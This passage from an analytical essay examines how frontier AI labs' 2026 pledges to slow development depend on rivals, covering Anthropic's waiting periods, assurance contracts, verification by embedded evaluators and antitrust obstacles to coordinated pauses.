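Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump at the end of September. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

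These are mostly measures that a lab can take whether or not its rivals do. Audits may help a company find its own mistakes, and they don't require it to fall behind. The labs therefore agreed within three weeks on steps that hardly depended on what the others did, but not on the slowdown their leaders had just endorsed. We would expect this if the main obstacle is what a lab would lose by slowing down, although a White House that wanted faster progress may also have kept a slowdown out of the discussions.

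### What Anthropic has done alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that outside evaluators have begun working at Anthropic. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, though Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition had been met.

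Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No security incident had prompted the delay.

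Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, at least at first. So Anthropic is prepared to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. This is the closest any lab has come to putting a number on how much its restraint depends on others. The difference could be because waiting alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, or because it would have little effect.

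In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time these steps would gain. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI progress.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

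The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They are based on the assumptions that the 14-day wait lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

By the same method, the six-week delay in pretraining holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects this is a slight underestimate. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Amodei is talking about how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race, while Lifland is estimating how much it slows dangerous capabilities. In the earlier illustration, lab A could delay the frontier by only one month on its own, however long it waited, because B was one month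 behind.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests investors did not expect a great cost to the company. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares them to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

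Amodei's further reason for acting first is that recruiting can spread responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. If he is right, a lab could gain more from a responsible practice than it gives up, and the practice spreads without any agreement between labs. He adds that this works best for the leading company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company which leads in order to raise standards also makes others race faster.

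### Pledges that take effect together

Labs could replace these loose conditions with exact ones by signing an assurance contract, in which pledges bind only once enough labs have signed. Suppose a step-level good needs contributions from three of the five labs, and the contract takes effect with three signatures. A lab that signs loses nothing if too few others do, whereas a lab that contributed without the contract would lose 25.

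Labs may still prefer to leave the effort to others. If the contract takes effect, a lab that signed ends up with 75 and a lab that stayed out ends up with 100. Suppose a lab expects each of its rivals to sign with a probability of 0.9. There is a 5 per cent chance that exactly two others sign, in which case the lab gains 75 by signing, and a 95 per cent chance that three or four do, in which case it loses 25 by signing. It therefore does better not to sign. By the pivotality formula, this is true whenever the probability that each rival signs is above 0.73.

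Requiring all five signatures removes this temptation but lets any one lab block the deal. For example, a lab that puts d at 0.2 expects to gain only 20 from the good and won't contribute 25 to it. The table shows how much requiring unanimity matters if each lab signs independently with a given probability.

| Chance that each lab signs | Chance of at least three signatures | Chance of five signatures |
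|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 84% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 59% |

It also matters which labs sign. In the illustration with lags, a contract that any three labs could trigger would take effect if C, D and E signed, even though they couldn't delay the frontier at all. A contract for a three-month slowdown should instead require the signature of every lab within three months of the leader, which means A, B and C. Each of the three could then block it, but each can already spoil a three-month slowdown by carrying on. The labs could reduce the damage from a refusal by making the length of the slowdown depend on who signs, such as two months if only A and B sign and six months if C signs as well.

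None of the statements from 2026 is a contract of this kind. Anthropic's June statement comes closest, but it has no signatures, no date and no test for deciding when the other labs have done enough.

A proposal from May 2026 would have researchers, rather than companies, pledge to stop working on more capable models once, say, 500 others have promised the same. Someone who quits alone loses a salary and probably changes nothing, since the lab can hire a replacement. With the pledge, nobody has to quit until enough people have signed to make a difference. The organisers could keep the names secret until then to protect signatories from their employers.

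A researcher who expects the pledge to succeed anyway is still tempted to stay out, because they can keep both their job and the benefits of a slowdown. Requiring every researcher to sign would not work in a group of thousands. If the pledge instead depended on a simple count, most of the signatures could come from one lab, and its rivals would then pull ahead. The pledge should therefore require a minimum share of researchers at each leading lab to sign. It may also become less effective over time, because a lab has less to fear from a walkout as AI does more of the work. Axios reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code by June.

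Over a thousand employees signed the request in the July statement, but that doesn't show how many would give up their jobs.

### Checking that others have stopped

A lab that makes a conditional promise needs a way to tell whether the others have met the condition. Outsiders can easily see whether a lab has released a model. Training is harder to observe, and a 14-day wait before using a model for research may leave no trace outside the company.

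The safety policies differ in what a lab would do when it knows little about its rivals. Under the clause that OpenAI adopted in 2025, a lab has to keep its own safeguards if it can't confirm that its rivals are careless, whereas under Anthropic's June statement it carries on developing if it can't confirm that they are showing restraint. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the situations in its appendix have arisen. Confirming restraint also gets harder as the number of labs that must stop increases. If a lab is 90 per cent sure, independently, that each of its four rivals has stopped, it is only 66 per cent sure that all four have.

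Evaluators inside the labs could supply the missing information. Amodei calls placing them there the key step in verifying any commitment to pacing, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's policy also includes a plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development, which would help evaluators check that nobody had used a new model too early.

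But evaluators at Anthropic let OpenAI check whether Anthropic has stopped, without telling Anthropic anything about OpenAI. Anthropic may have been able to promise evaluators unconditionally because they burden the company little compared with a slowdown, and because once its rivals admit evaluators too, each lab can check whether the others have stopped.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and an agreement to delay new models looks much like an agreement of that kind. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger public safety. According to Lawfare, real and perceived uncertainty about the law discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and the problem is most severe for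 a coordinated pause.

Even a public statement carries some legal risk. When a company publicly offered to raise prices if a rival followed, American regulators treated the offer as an invitation to collude. An offer to slow down if others do has a similar form. Legal advice may be why the labs' statements are vague about names and numbers.

The case for an antitrust exemption is that labs may legally slow down on their own, which is the kind of restraint they are least willing to show, but risk prosecution if they promise one another to slow down, as in an assurance contract. If a joint delay of a few months made a catastrophe noticeably less likely, the benefit would far exceed what customers lost by waiting.

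The case against an exemption is that labs might profit from a joint slowdown that made nobody safer, because they could spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer. If slowing down together saved each lab 10 instead of costing it 25, all five would want to do it even if d were zero. A regulator would find it hard to tell this motive from concern about safety, and Gomez's charge that the leading labs want a cartel would then be justified. This is another reason for a government to supervise the talks and make any exemption narrow and time-limited.

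Anthropic has made a more modest request, asking regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law already allows. A legal waiting period would avoid the problem, because if the government required every frontier lab to wait 60 days, the labs wouldn't have to agree on anything, and officials rather than rivals would check that they complied. That gives a sincere lab a good reason to want government involvement, which Sacks took as a sign of bad faith. A lab that wanted protection from competition might also ask for it, so the details of the rules matter. Replying to the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

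### How far to trust the conditions

The labs' conditions best fit the view that safety depends on which labs take part. Google referred to "all relevant organisations", the Anthropic Institute referred to developers at or near the frontier, and Anthropic's policy refers to every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model. No lab has offered to slow down if three others do. Legal caution might explain why a lab would not make such an offer in a public appeal to rivals, but it is less likely to explain Anthropic's policy, because a promise there that depended on most competitors would have been no riskier than one that depended on all of them.

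The labs and their critics disagree about which labs would have to join. In his second essay, Amodei concentrates on American legislation and says little about China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than the American lead over China, so Chinese labs would probably have to take part.

Labs' actions give some support to the gradual view. Anthropic has admitted evaluators, delayed pretraining and adopted a short wait without any promise from its rivals, which would make little sense if it thought one lab's efforts achieved nothing. But these steps also protect its own models and reputation, and they are small compared with what it asks of the whole industry.

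Conditional promises are weak evidence of what a lab would do when the condition is unlikely to be met, because the lab probably won't have to keep them. If a lab sees a 2 per cent chance that its rivals will all slow down, a promise to join them at a cost of 25 has an expected cost of only 0.5, which a little good publicity would offset. A lab that intends to race also has reason to make the promise, since it gains if its rivals believe it and slow down. The September statements came less than two months before an election, while some legislators were calling for a crackdown. Berkowitz suggests that endorsing a slower pace may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hadn't chosen.

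Statements that embarrass a lab deserve more trust. Anthropic damaged its reputation for putting safety first when it gave up its promise to pause alone. The admission wasn't purely against its interest, because the company also gained more freedom to compete. But it is better evidence of how Anthropic expects to behave than another declaration of support for pacing.

Anthropic may soon provide a more exact statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027. If the framework specifies which labs would have to slow down, what proof Anthropic would accept and how long Anthropic itself would delay, rivals could commit to the same terms, and outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had kept its word.
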